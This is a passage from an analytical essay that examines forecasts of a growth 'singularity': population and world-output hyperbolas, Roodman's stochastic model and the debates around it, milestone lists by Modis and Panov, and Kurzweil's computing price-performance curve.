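Kremer's feedback requires that people produce ideas and that better technology produce more people. The second condition stopped holding because of the demographic transition. In this process, death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, while birth rates stay high, so population grows quickly. Later, birth rates fall too and growth slows.

When the doomsday paper came out, many countries were in the middle of this process, with far fewer deaths than before and almost as many births. The fast growth of the 1960s, which pushed population further above the equation's predictions, therefore came largely from a temporary gap between birth and death rates. According to Johansen and Sornette, world population growth peaked in 1970 at 2.1% a year.

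Births fell as incomes rose. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family size they want, and schooling makes each child more expensive. Education and paid work give women other options, and contraception lets couples act on their preferences. Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, calls the link between low fertility, prosperity and women's education a consistent pattern of the past half-century. In November 1960, a pregnant mother of two teenagers in Nova Scotia who had read the doomsday story wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon correct itself if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found her letter in von Foerster's files, along with his reply agreeing with all of it.

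The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the reduction that von Foerster and his students had calculated for their peoplo-stat. According to Nater (2026), in *Experts*, two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

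Population growth stopped accelerating because people changed how they used their growing wealth, not because of famine or a shortage of inventors. No one could have foreseen this change from the 24 estimates, because until then better technology had mostly meant more people. A larger population may still produce more ideas. Whether economic output kept accelerating after 1970 is a separate question, as is whether machines could replace people as the source of ideas and so restart the feedback loop.

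### New dates after the slowdown

Some physicists kept the hyperbola but revised its date. Johansen and Sornette fitted UN figures for the years 0 to 1998 and found that end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 could all describe the acceleration. Later dates fit the recent figures better but the early ones worse. When they left the date free, the best fit gave 2078. The 1960 equation can also fit other dates. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with doomsday near 2100 by raising the power in the equation from 0.99 to 1.17.

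To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added a wave to the curve, with cycles that shorten as the end date approaches. This added three parameters, cut the typical error to about a quarter, and moved the best date to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, adding or removing a few points at either end. Seven versions gave dates within 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which stopped in 1970 and so contained none of the slowdown, gave a clearly different fit, and they left it out of the range. The ± 10 years therefore measures how much the date varies between similar fits, not the chance that the equation is wrong.

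Johansen and Sornette didn't expect an infinite population either. They interpreted the date as the centre of an abrupt change of regime, and the slowdown since 1970 as its beginning. They compared the process to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. Growth peaked about 80 years before their date, but that is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. Their interpretation may be right, but it is hard to test because they count the slowdown as evidence for the approaching singularity, when further acceleration would also have counted.

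Yakovenko plotted 1 divided by population against time, much as landslide forecasters do with rates of movement, so he didn't have to choose an end date before drawing the chart. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight, and extending it to zero gives 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from it. Yakovenko therefore replaced the hyperbola with a curve that follows it at first but rounds off into a peak:

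N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is a constant, and the 32 years determine how wide the peak is. In his fitted version, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN's count is already higher, at about 8.3 billion, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko's curve is also symmetrical around 2030. It puts population at about 5.8 billion in 1998, 32 years before the peak, and therefore at 5.8 billion again in 2062. World population has not yet begun to fall, so the data cannot show how fast it will, and the predicted loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years comes entirely from the choice of formula.

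## World economic output since 10,000 BCE

World population growth has been slowing since about 1970, but an economy can also grow by producing more per person. If better technology raises output, and higher output funds better technology, growth could keep accelerating after population levels off. Several economists have therefore looked for acceleration in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

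### How economists reconstruct GWP

Statistics offices began measuring national output only in the twentieth century. For earlier dates, economists multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of average income. The series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion. These are 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. By 1700 the series has 603 million people with an average income of $658. Population had grown about 150-fold and income by only 65%, so the early GWP figures mostly reflect population estimates. Between 1820 and 2019, population grew sevenfold and income nearly fourteenfold, bringing GWP to $73.6 trillion.

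Roodman's only world income figures from before 1500 were for the years 1 and 1000. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. For the Black Death, this probably gets the direction of the change wrong, at least in Europe, where historians think the survivors grew richer. In the series, average world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

The economist Brad De Long relied even more heavily on population. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998), he noticed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income. De Long assumed the same relationship held in earlier periods and used it to estimate income from population growth. He also multiplied the growth in income since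 1800 by four to allow for goods that did not exist then, and admitted that this figure was somewhat arbitrary. World output grew about 2,200-fold between the year 1 and 2000 with this allowance, and about 560-fold without it.

The population estimates mostly agree, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman gave his oldest data points about a third as much weight as the modern ones.

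### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of separate exponentials. In his account, a new way of producing things, such as farming, starts small and grows at its own steady rate within a slower-growing economy. Once it outgrows the rest, the whole economy grows at the new rate.

Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to De Long's series, with the allowance for new goods. One simply adds four exponentials together. The version he preferred uses three, with extra parameters for how abruptly each era replaces the one before. In his revision of May 2000, it gave these results:

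| Era | Doubling time | Became dominant | Output at the end of the era, relative to earlier eras continuing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Over 580 times by 2000 |

In each era, the economy doubled roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. For the hunting era, the comparison is with the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next era sped up by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate, but its precision depends on the choice of curve. The four-exponential version gave a range from under three weeks to four years, and a first attempt, announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave one month to four years.

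Hanson estimated when the next era would begin by assuming that output grows by a similar factor in each era. In his preferred version, growth in the hunting and farming eras implied that the industrial era should have ended in 1976 or 1996, both already past, while the brain record gave 2072. Another way of counting the growth gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson concluded that a new era would probably begin within the next century if the pattern held. The evidence for that pattern is two completed economic eras and a record of brain sizes, which he acknowledged is not directly comparable to output.

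He also tested how well the models could predict twentieth-century growth using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential version forecast that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, largely because it dated the shift to industrial growth about 40 years later than the full record indicates.

The years since 2000 provide another test. The preferred version, from which Hanson derived his two-week doubling time, has the world halfway through a slow change to a doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies growth of about 5.4% a year in the 2010s. Growth was well below that in Roodman's series, at 3.5% a year, or about 4.2% with De Long's allowance for new goods. If the speed-up factors apply instead to the actual doubling time of about 20 years, they give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks. Hanson later forecast, in *Testing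 My Growth Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, a doubling time of a month or less, starting within a century or so.

### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Hanson also fitted a simple hyperbola, which missed the data by 10% on average, against 1.7% for his preferred version, and became infinite in 2004. A curve of that kind has no room for plagues or lucky inventions. Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added them to the power equation:

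growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ accounts for wear and forgotten knowledge, and its fitted value is very small. The shocks matter more, because a plague that cuts output also slows later growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, Roodman imagines a history in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier, leading to more and more breakthroughs.

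For any choice of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks, the equation assigns probabilities to the possible values of each GWP figure, given the one before it. Roodman chose the values that made the whole recorded sequence most probable. This method works even when the figures are unevenly spaced, as they are here, with gaps running from 5,000 years at the start to nine at the end. His preferred fit used 35 figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He left out earlier dates because the evolution of language had changed how ideas spread, and used one figure per decade after 1950 so that short booms and recessions would not distort the result.

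The estimated feedback exponent was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of gross world product therefore raised the growth rate by about 46%. A model of exponential growth with random shocks fitted much worse.

Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in some and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. The median date for reaching infinity was 1527 CE. In simulations starting from actual 2019 output, the median was 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and the probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69.

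The equation gives a growth rate of about 7% a year for an economy the size of 2019's, twice the actual rate. The predicted date follows from this figure. Starting from that rate, the formula for the time to infinity gives 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or about 25 years, and the random shocks push the median a little later.

Roodman had hoped that adding shocks would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. The probability of 1 in 10^69 shows that shocks now hardly matter in the equation, because an economy as large as today's outgrows any likely setback. Both that probability and the 16 years assume that the equation is correct. The 16 years measure only how precisely the data fix the median date.

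Other choices of data gave medians between 2041 and 2073. Errors in the oldest figures mattered little. Raising or lowering them by a factor of nearly three, and later ones by less, moved the median by only three or four years. Recent data mattered much more. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data moved the projected date of infinite output 16 years later. The end date of a hyperbola fitted to an ordinary exponential similarly moves later as data are added.

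### Roodman's tests of his own model

For a stricter test, Roodman refitted the model at each date using only the earlier figures, then compared actual output with 10,000 simulated paths. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of them. In 1870 and 1913 it was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the previous jump. Output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and neighbouring results would be unrelated. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

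The table below compares actual growth in Roodman's series with the rate his fitted equation gives for an economy of the size reached midway through each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth by the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 0.03% | 2,400 | 0.04% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 550 | 0.11% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 | 0.18% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 | 0.26% |
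| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 | 0.36% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 130 | 0.47% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 | 0.63% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8% | 15 | 2.2% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4% | 20 | 3.4% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.4% | 20 | 5.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 20 | 6.5% |

For the first 1,700 years CE, economic growth was well below the equation's rate, and it was then above that rate until 1970. The two rates matched between 1970 and 1990, but only because the equation's rate was rising past an actual rate that had already fallen. A check of the fit in 1990 would have found little wrong, much as with the population forecast of 1960. By the 2010s, actual growth was only about half the equation's rate.

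The table also helps explain why people disagree about whether the industrial revolution was a break from trend. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020), a short page from a project that studies AI forecasting, reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend in a crude graph of doubling time against GWP. But a line through the whole record is fitted partly to data from the industrial revolution itself. Roodman's full fit is also close for 1700 to 1820. The industrial revolution shows up as a break when the fit uses only earlier data.

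Combining population and income per person into one figure also smooths the record. Population growth accelerated first, and rising income per person became the main source of output growth after 1820. When Roodman fitted his model to income per person alone, the jump in income was so sudden that the median simulated path, starting in 10,000 BCE, became infinite before 6600 BCE.

Roodman also built a more detailed economy, without random shocks, in which output depends on technology, capital, population, education and natural resources. Production increases the first four and depletes the fifth, which regrows by 0.1% a year. At first the regrowth helps, bringing the take-off about a thousand years earlier than with fixed resources. But as output soars, it depletes the resources faster than they recover, and output crashes to zero. The run shows that the feedback which produces an explosion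 in one version can produce a crash in another. It is not a forecast of collapse, because Roodman chose the numbers for illustration and people in this economy never change their behaviour as resources run out. He took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thought one possible result was a large but finite explosion, most plausibly through AI.

### The dispute over growth before industry

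If growth was already accelerating for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, a long-running feedback loop is a natural explanation. Otherwise, the record may contain little more than one large jump. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that the evidence doesn't show which happened, and that a single transition fits it at least as well as long-run acceleration.

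Garfinkel first objected that, as far as he could tell, the population figures Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He still fitted the power equation to population up to 1700 and got a feedback exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so even if the figures were reliable, they would not rule out exponential growth before industrialization.

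His second objection was that a recent jump in growth will often make a hyperbola look like the best simple curve. Suppose output had grown at a steady 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1800, and at a steady 3% since. Growth would be 60 times as fast in the second period, and the economy would be about 500 times as large at the midpoint of the second period as at the midpoint of the first. Since 500^0.66 is about 60, a forecaster comparing the two periods would find a feedback exponent of about 0.66, even though the economy's size had no effect on its growth rate in either period. Extending the resulting hyperbola would predict infinite output, although nothing in this history suggests that growth will change again.

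Garfinkel also doubted that one equation could cover such different economies. Early farmers grew richer by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, while modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. The surge after 1500 was partly due to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data and illustrated the problem with a calculation. In the usual figures, output grew roughly fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and output only doubled from then to 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible.

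An error of that size is quite possible. Roodman's series has a world population of 168 million in the year 1, while Johansen and Sornette's figure is 300 million. If their figure replaces Roodman's and the rest of his series is unchanged, output grew by about 0.045% a year both in the 10,000 years before the year 1 and in the 1,500 years after it. Whether growth accelerated between those two periods therefore depends entirely on which estimate is right.

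Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the doubtful figures removes evidence on both sides, including the slow growth of the first millennium, which fits a hyperbola badly. In his view, the remaining data show a clear acceleration since 1500 that three separate exponentials fit terribly, and continuous acceleration is a simpler theory with fewer parameters. He added that the idea of distinct revolutions comes from the same sort of guesswork about the past that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Both a long trend and a single transition predict acceleration after 1500, so data from that period can't distinguish between them.

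Roodman's main reply was that, in much of his document, Garfinkel had tested whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1, as in Kremer's model. Rejecting that value doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, which requires only that B be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He had concentrated on B = 1 partly because the archaeological records, which use radiocarbon dates to track population, are too rough to distinguish smaller values from zero. His range for B based on the figures before 1700 runs from below zero almost to Roodman's estimate. It excludes 1, which counts against Kremer's model, but leaves Roodman's open.

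Roodman also conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own tests suggested, and that the episodes might all be over. But he complained that no one had a simple theory of how one era leads to the next. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials requires the seeds of every later economic revolution to have existed 2 million years ago, each growing at its own rate until it became large enough to notice.

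By the end, the two sides' views differed less than their models did, and neither view supported a specific date such as 2047. Christiano said his forecast from history alone was "maybe, maybe not", and that nobody should trust the particular dates from Roodman's model. Garfinkel thought even a history of two sudden jumps would make another more likely than not at some point.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

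The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the trend had ended around 1960. His plot of doubling times against years before 2020 shows a line heading towards zero that then turns away. Moving the reference date can hide that turn, but the slowdown doesn't depend on which date is used. For output, 1970 is a better date for the turn than 1960. In Roodman's series, the doubling time was shortest in the 1960s, at about 14 years, when output grew by 4.9% a year. Growth fell to 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.0% in the 1980s and 1990s, then recovered to 3.8% in the 2000s and 3.5% in the 2010s.

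Alexander's explanation was that greater wealth no longer produced more inventors. Once families became smaller, higher output went into machines and living standards instead of more people, and machines such as tractors could replace farm workers but not invent anything. He suggested that AI able to do research could restore the link.

He also claimed that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have used the trend to predict an infinity in the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's figures without the allowance for new goods and finds a less regular pattern. Growth between the years 0 and 500 points to an infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 to one in about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 to one in the late twentieth century. AI Impacts also found that growth had fallen far behind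 the long-run trend.

The recent growth rate may overstate long-term prospects, because part of it comes from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, and that part will end once they have caught up. Roodman summarized the conventional expectation as world growth of 2.5% a year or less later this century, as population growth slows and fewer countries are left to catch up.

Roodman's paper appeared online again in May 2026 with the same text and data as in 2020. The gap between his model and actual world output has probably widened since 2020. On the model's median path, output in 2026 is about two-thirds higher than in 2019. Growth at the rate of the 2010s would have added only 28%, and the world economy also had a pandemic recession in 2020.

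Recent work on productivity supports breaks more than smooth acceleration. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grows in roughly equal steps, which became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that equal steps fit better than exponential growth across countries and periods. Equal steps correspond to a feedback exponent of −1, so the percentage growth rate falls between breaks. These findings cover only productivity, and total output can still grow faster through more workers and capital.

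If growth has risen in separate jumps, predictions of infinite output on a calculable date are less credible, but another jump remains possible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that his case for taking explosive growth seriously would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate eras, but that its conclusions would still look about right. He relied partly on Hanson's extrapolation, while admitting that there is no strong reason for eras to follow a regular pattern. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues more cautiously that economists don't fully understand why growth rose so much over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. They should therefore give some probability to another large rise, though the historical record alone isn't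 enough to determine how much.

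## Lists of historical milestones

Estimates of population and output do not cover the time before humans, so some forecasters look for acceleration over billions of years in lists of turning points, from the origin of life to the internet. They plot the gap between each event and the next against the event's age, with both axes logarithmic. On one such list, people invented agriculture 11,000 years ago, and the next event, the wheel and writing, came about 6,100 years later. The industrial revolution began 225 years ago, and modern physics followed after 125 years. In both cases the gap is about 55% of the event's age. When the gap is a constant share of the age, the points form a straight line, which forecasters read as acceleration.

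### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's milestones

A chart of this kind in Kurzweil's 2005 book combines fifteen lists, including those of the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter around a straight line. Kurzweil did not fit an equation to them, and he based his 2045 date for the Singularity on projections of computing power.

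Most of the fifteen lists had already appeared in the work of Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting firm. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) explains that he began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he gathered twelve lists from other people and added one of his own, for a total of 302 dates. He sorted the dates into time buckets that grow longer further back in time, choosing the buckets so that each held one cluster of dates. He then took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

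Taking one milestone from each bucket helps to produce the straight line, because the buckets lengthen with age and so space the milestones fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The dates are also rough, with those listed for humans' mastery of fire ranging from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago.

The most recent milestones matter most for any forecast but have the least support. Modis added his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's covered it, and that list put the whole period in its last entry. The canonical milestones of the last hundred years therefore depend largely on Modis's own choices.

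### Hyperbolas that end in the late 2020s

Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential and wrote in 2005 that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. The canonical list contradicts this, because the gap between its milestones is 125 years after the industrial revolution and 45 years after 1950. The rate of milestones therefore rose about threefold in 175 years, while doubling every decade would have raised it nearly 200,000-fold.

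In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to the version of the list that Kurzweil charted, which leaves out the Big Bang. The exponential had an R² of 0.28 and the hyperbola 0.999. Each gap between milestones on the fitted hyperbola is about half the time remaining until 2029.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, reports almost the same equation for this list, with an end date of 2027.

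| List | Events | Milestones per year in year t | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as charted by Kurzweil | 27 | 2.054 / (2029 − t) | 2029 | 0.999 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 / (2027 − t) | 2027 | 0.999 |

The gaps between milestones range from 45 years to 6 billion years, so R² would be about 0.98 even if the gaps typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of two.

The predicted end dates are also sensitive to the choice of events. Under Panov's equation, his last gap alone, from 1950 to 1991, implies an end date of 2027. If he had chosen a final event ten years later, that date would have been 2046. Slides by Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give 2004 for what he calls the Panov–Diakonov singularity.

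*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) refitted both lists with a different technique. Panov's list gave 2016, plus or minus 3 years, and Modis's gave 2058, plus or minus 18. The paper counted Modis's dates back from 2020, although he had counted from 2000, so the second figure should be about 2038. The two dates are still about two decades apart. Bellina and colleagues consider a reliable date almost impossible to estimate.

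They also argue that a model that moves in separate steps has no singularity, but that depends on how quickly the time between steps shrinks. In their own worked example, the gaps between milestones are about 45, 30 and 20 years. If each gap continues to be a third shorter than the last, infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time.

### Modis's S-curve

Like Korotayev, Modis expected the pace of change to fall, but he used a different method. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. Modis never measured complexity directly. Equal importance is also a large assumption, because on Panov's list it would make the end of the Communist bloc as important as the origin of life.

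Modis then plotted complexity against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date, and fitted two curves. In the first, complexity grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, so each gap is 47% of the one before. Although he called this curve exponential, it is a hyperbola when plotted against time. The second is the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which peaks where the logistic is steepest.

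The bell curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the first curve. These figures don't rule out either curve, and Modis warned that they omit some sources of error. He also argued that the first curve defied common sense because it would place all future milestones within less than 26 years. The bell curve puts the fastest change around 1990. Assuming that the S-curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life.

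The two readings made very different forecasts:

| Reading | Milestones expected after the internet |
|---|---|
| Exponential in milestone number | 2008, 2015, 2018, then ever faster |
| Logistic | About 2033 to 2038, then gaps of 45 and 69 years |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | About five between 1995 and the start of 2026 |

Modis reported in his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the first three milestones in the top row had appeared. But there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone. A supporter of acceleration could nominate the smartphone, deep learning and large language models, and the method provides no basis for excluding them.

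In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. The fourteenth, which is new, is artificial intelligence, together with big data and social media, and he dates it to 2023. That is 28 years after the internet. His logistic curve had predicted 38 years and his exponential curve 13, so the logistic came closer.

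However, the new list gives little direct evidence of a slowdown. The last four gaps between its milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. The complexity that AI adds depends on when the next milestone arrives, which nobody knows yet. The predicted decline comes from the bell curve, which Modis fitted to the thirteen earlier milestones, with an R² of 0.980, and used to forecast the next one for around 2050.

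The estimated time of fastest change has also moved, from around 1990 in the 2002 fit to around 2015 in the new one. Such estimates tend to shift in early logistic fits.

### How forgetting can look like acceleration

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and older events leave fewer traces. Someone compiling a list may therefore include the telegraph and the transistor separately but merge a thousand years of the Stone Age into one entry. The horizontal axis also forces the points nearest the present to have short gaps, because an event from 50 years ago cannot have a gap of 1,000 years after it. Two of the lists that Modis used end with "Present" or "Us" as a milestone, which makes the last gap exactly as long as the age of the event before it.

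Forgetting alone can make events that happen at a steady rate seem to accelerate. Suppose one important event happens every ten years, but the compiler of a list remembers only those from 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago, and so on, each twice as old as the last.

| Remembered event (years ago) | Share remembered from that event back to the next older one | Gap to next remembered event (years) | Apparent events per century | True events per century |
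|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 1 in 128 | 640 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 320 | 1 in 32 | 160 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 80 | 1 in 8 | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the chart is a perfectly straight line. The apparent rate is 2 divided by the number of years before the present, a hyperbola that becomes infinite today. Korotayev's fit to the canonical list has the same form, with 2.054 in place of 2. Real memories are less regular, so a fitted end date could easily be a few decades away from the compiler's own time. The end dates of 2029 and 2027 fall less than 30 years after Modis and Panov compiled their lists.

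In the invented history, a compiler with the same habits working in 1500 or 1900 would find a singularity in that same year. Kevin Kelly gave a similar example in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, suggesting that Benjamin Franklin would have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed in Washington Monthly that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped short of the present, and that extending it put the Singularity "right on our doorstep", not 40 years away.

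Kelly went too far in claiming that any log-log chart would have this result. The false acceleration appears because the compiler leaves events out. If the compiler recorded every event in the invented history, all the gaps would be ten years and the line would be flat.

A fair test of the objection would need lists that people actually wrote in 1500 or 1900, and neither Kelly nor Korotayev used any. Fitting the hyperbola only to the gaps on the canonical list that had closed by the Renaissance gives an end date in the 2060s, nowhere near 1500, but this is not a real early forecast because people living around 2000 chose the events. Their list has a single milestone, the Renaissance, between the sixth century and the industrial revolution. A scholar writing in 1500 might have given separate entries to gunpowder, the compass, the Black Death, printing and the voyage of Columbus.

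### Do independent lists answer the objection?

Defenders reply that separate compilers reached the same result. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites independent Australian, Russian and American calculations that place a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev makes the most detailed case, comparing the lists compiled by Modis and Panov. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, and Panov in Moscow mostly from Russian ones. Neither knew of the other's project, and their original source lists had no work in common. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten events and Panov seven, and the two sets match poorly.

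Korotayev recalls that he at first had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the work seriously only when nearly the same equation fitted both lists.

The reply shows that neither man copied the other, and makes it unlikely that one compiler's eccentric choices produced the curve. But it doesn't address a bias they shared. Both wrote around the year 2000, when everyone knew more about the twentieth century than about the Stone Age. Two people whose knowledge declines in the same way for earlier periods will produce the same curve from different events. The poor match between the lists, which Korotayev offers as evidence of their independence, therefore also suggests that the curve depends more on how the events are spaced than on which events are listed.

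He also points out that the 1960 population equation has nearly the same form and end date, though he attributes much of the match in dates to coincidence. Population figures don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, so they are better evidence of acceleration in recent centuries. But they can't confirm a pattern that supposedly began billions of years before humans existed.

Measuring one quantity over the whole period would avoid the problem of choosing events. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the length of functional, non-repeated DNA in major groups of organisms against the time each group arose. They found roughly exponential growth, with a doubling every 376 million years, and thought growth might have been slightly faster than exponential. If each doubling counted as a milestone, biological milestones would have arrived at a nearly steady rate, without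 the hyperbola's acceleration. But extending the line back to a single pair of DNA letters puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon concluded that life came from elsewhere in the universe, but it is at least as likely that early genomes grew faster than the line implies.

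## Price and performance records of computers and other technologies

Records of price and performance are more objective than lists of milestones, because anyone can check what a machine cost and how fast it worked, while choosing milestones requires someone to judge what mattered. The record for computers is the best known, and Kurzweil based his predicted dates on it.

### From Moore's law to a century of computing

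Moore's law began in 1965, when the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and that figure held up well. The first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. The number therefore doubled every 2.05 years on average. The often-quoted figure of 18 months usually refers to computing speed, which rises faster because smaller transistors also work faster.

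Kurzweil preferred to track price-performance, the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys, because it also reflects better computer design. This measure also let him include machines built before the chip. His 49 machines range from electromechanical calculators of the kind used for the 1890 and 1900 US censuses, through relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines, to computers with integrated circuits. In his account, each of these five technologies follows an S-curve, but the next is already improving quickly as one approaches its limits, so the combined curve keeps rising. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

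A chain of S-curves keeps rising only if a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. If each technology ends up a thousand times better than the last and a new one matures every 20 years, the combined curve doubles about every two years. For growth to accelerate, new technologies must arrive at shorter intervals or bring larger improvements. Four past transitions are only modest evidence that a fifth will come in time to continue the trend.

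Kurzweil did find acceleration. On a chart where constant exponential growth would be a straight line, his machines followed an upward curve. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted a doubly exponential formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about 11 months in 2023.

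### Thresholds and dates

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to get dates from the formula. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he used 10^16, his estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions. He multiplied the figure for one brain by 10 billion people to get an estimate for all of humanity.

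| Computing power | Calculations per second | Year $1,000 buys it | Year one cent buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10^16 | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 10^26 | 2049 | 2059 |

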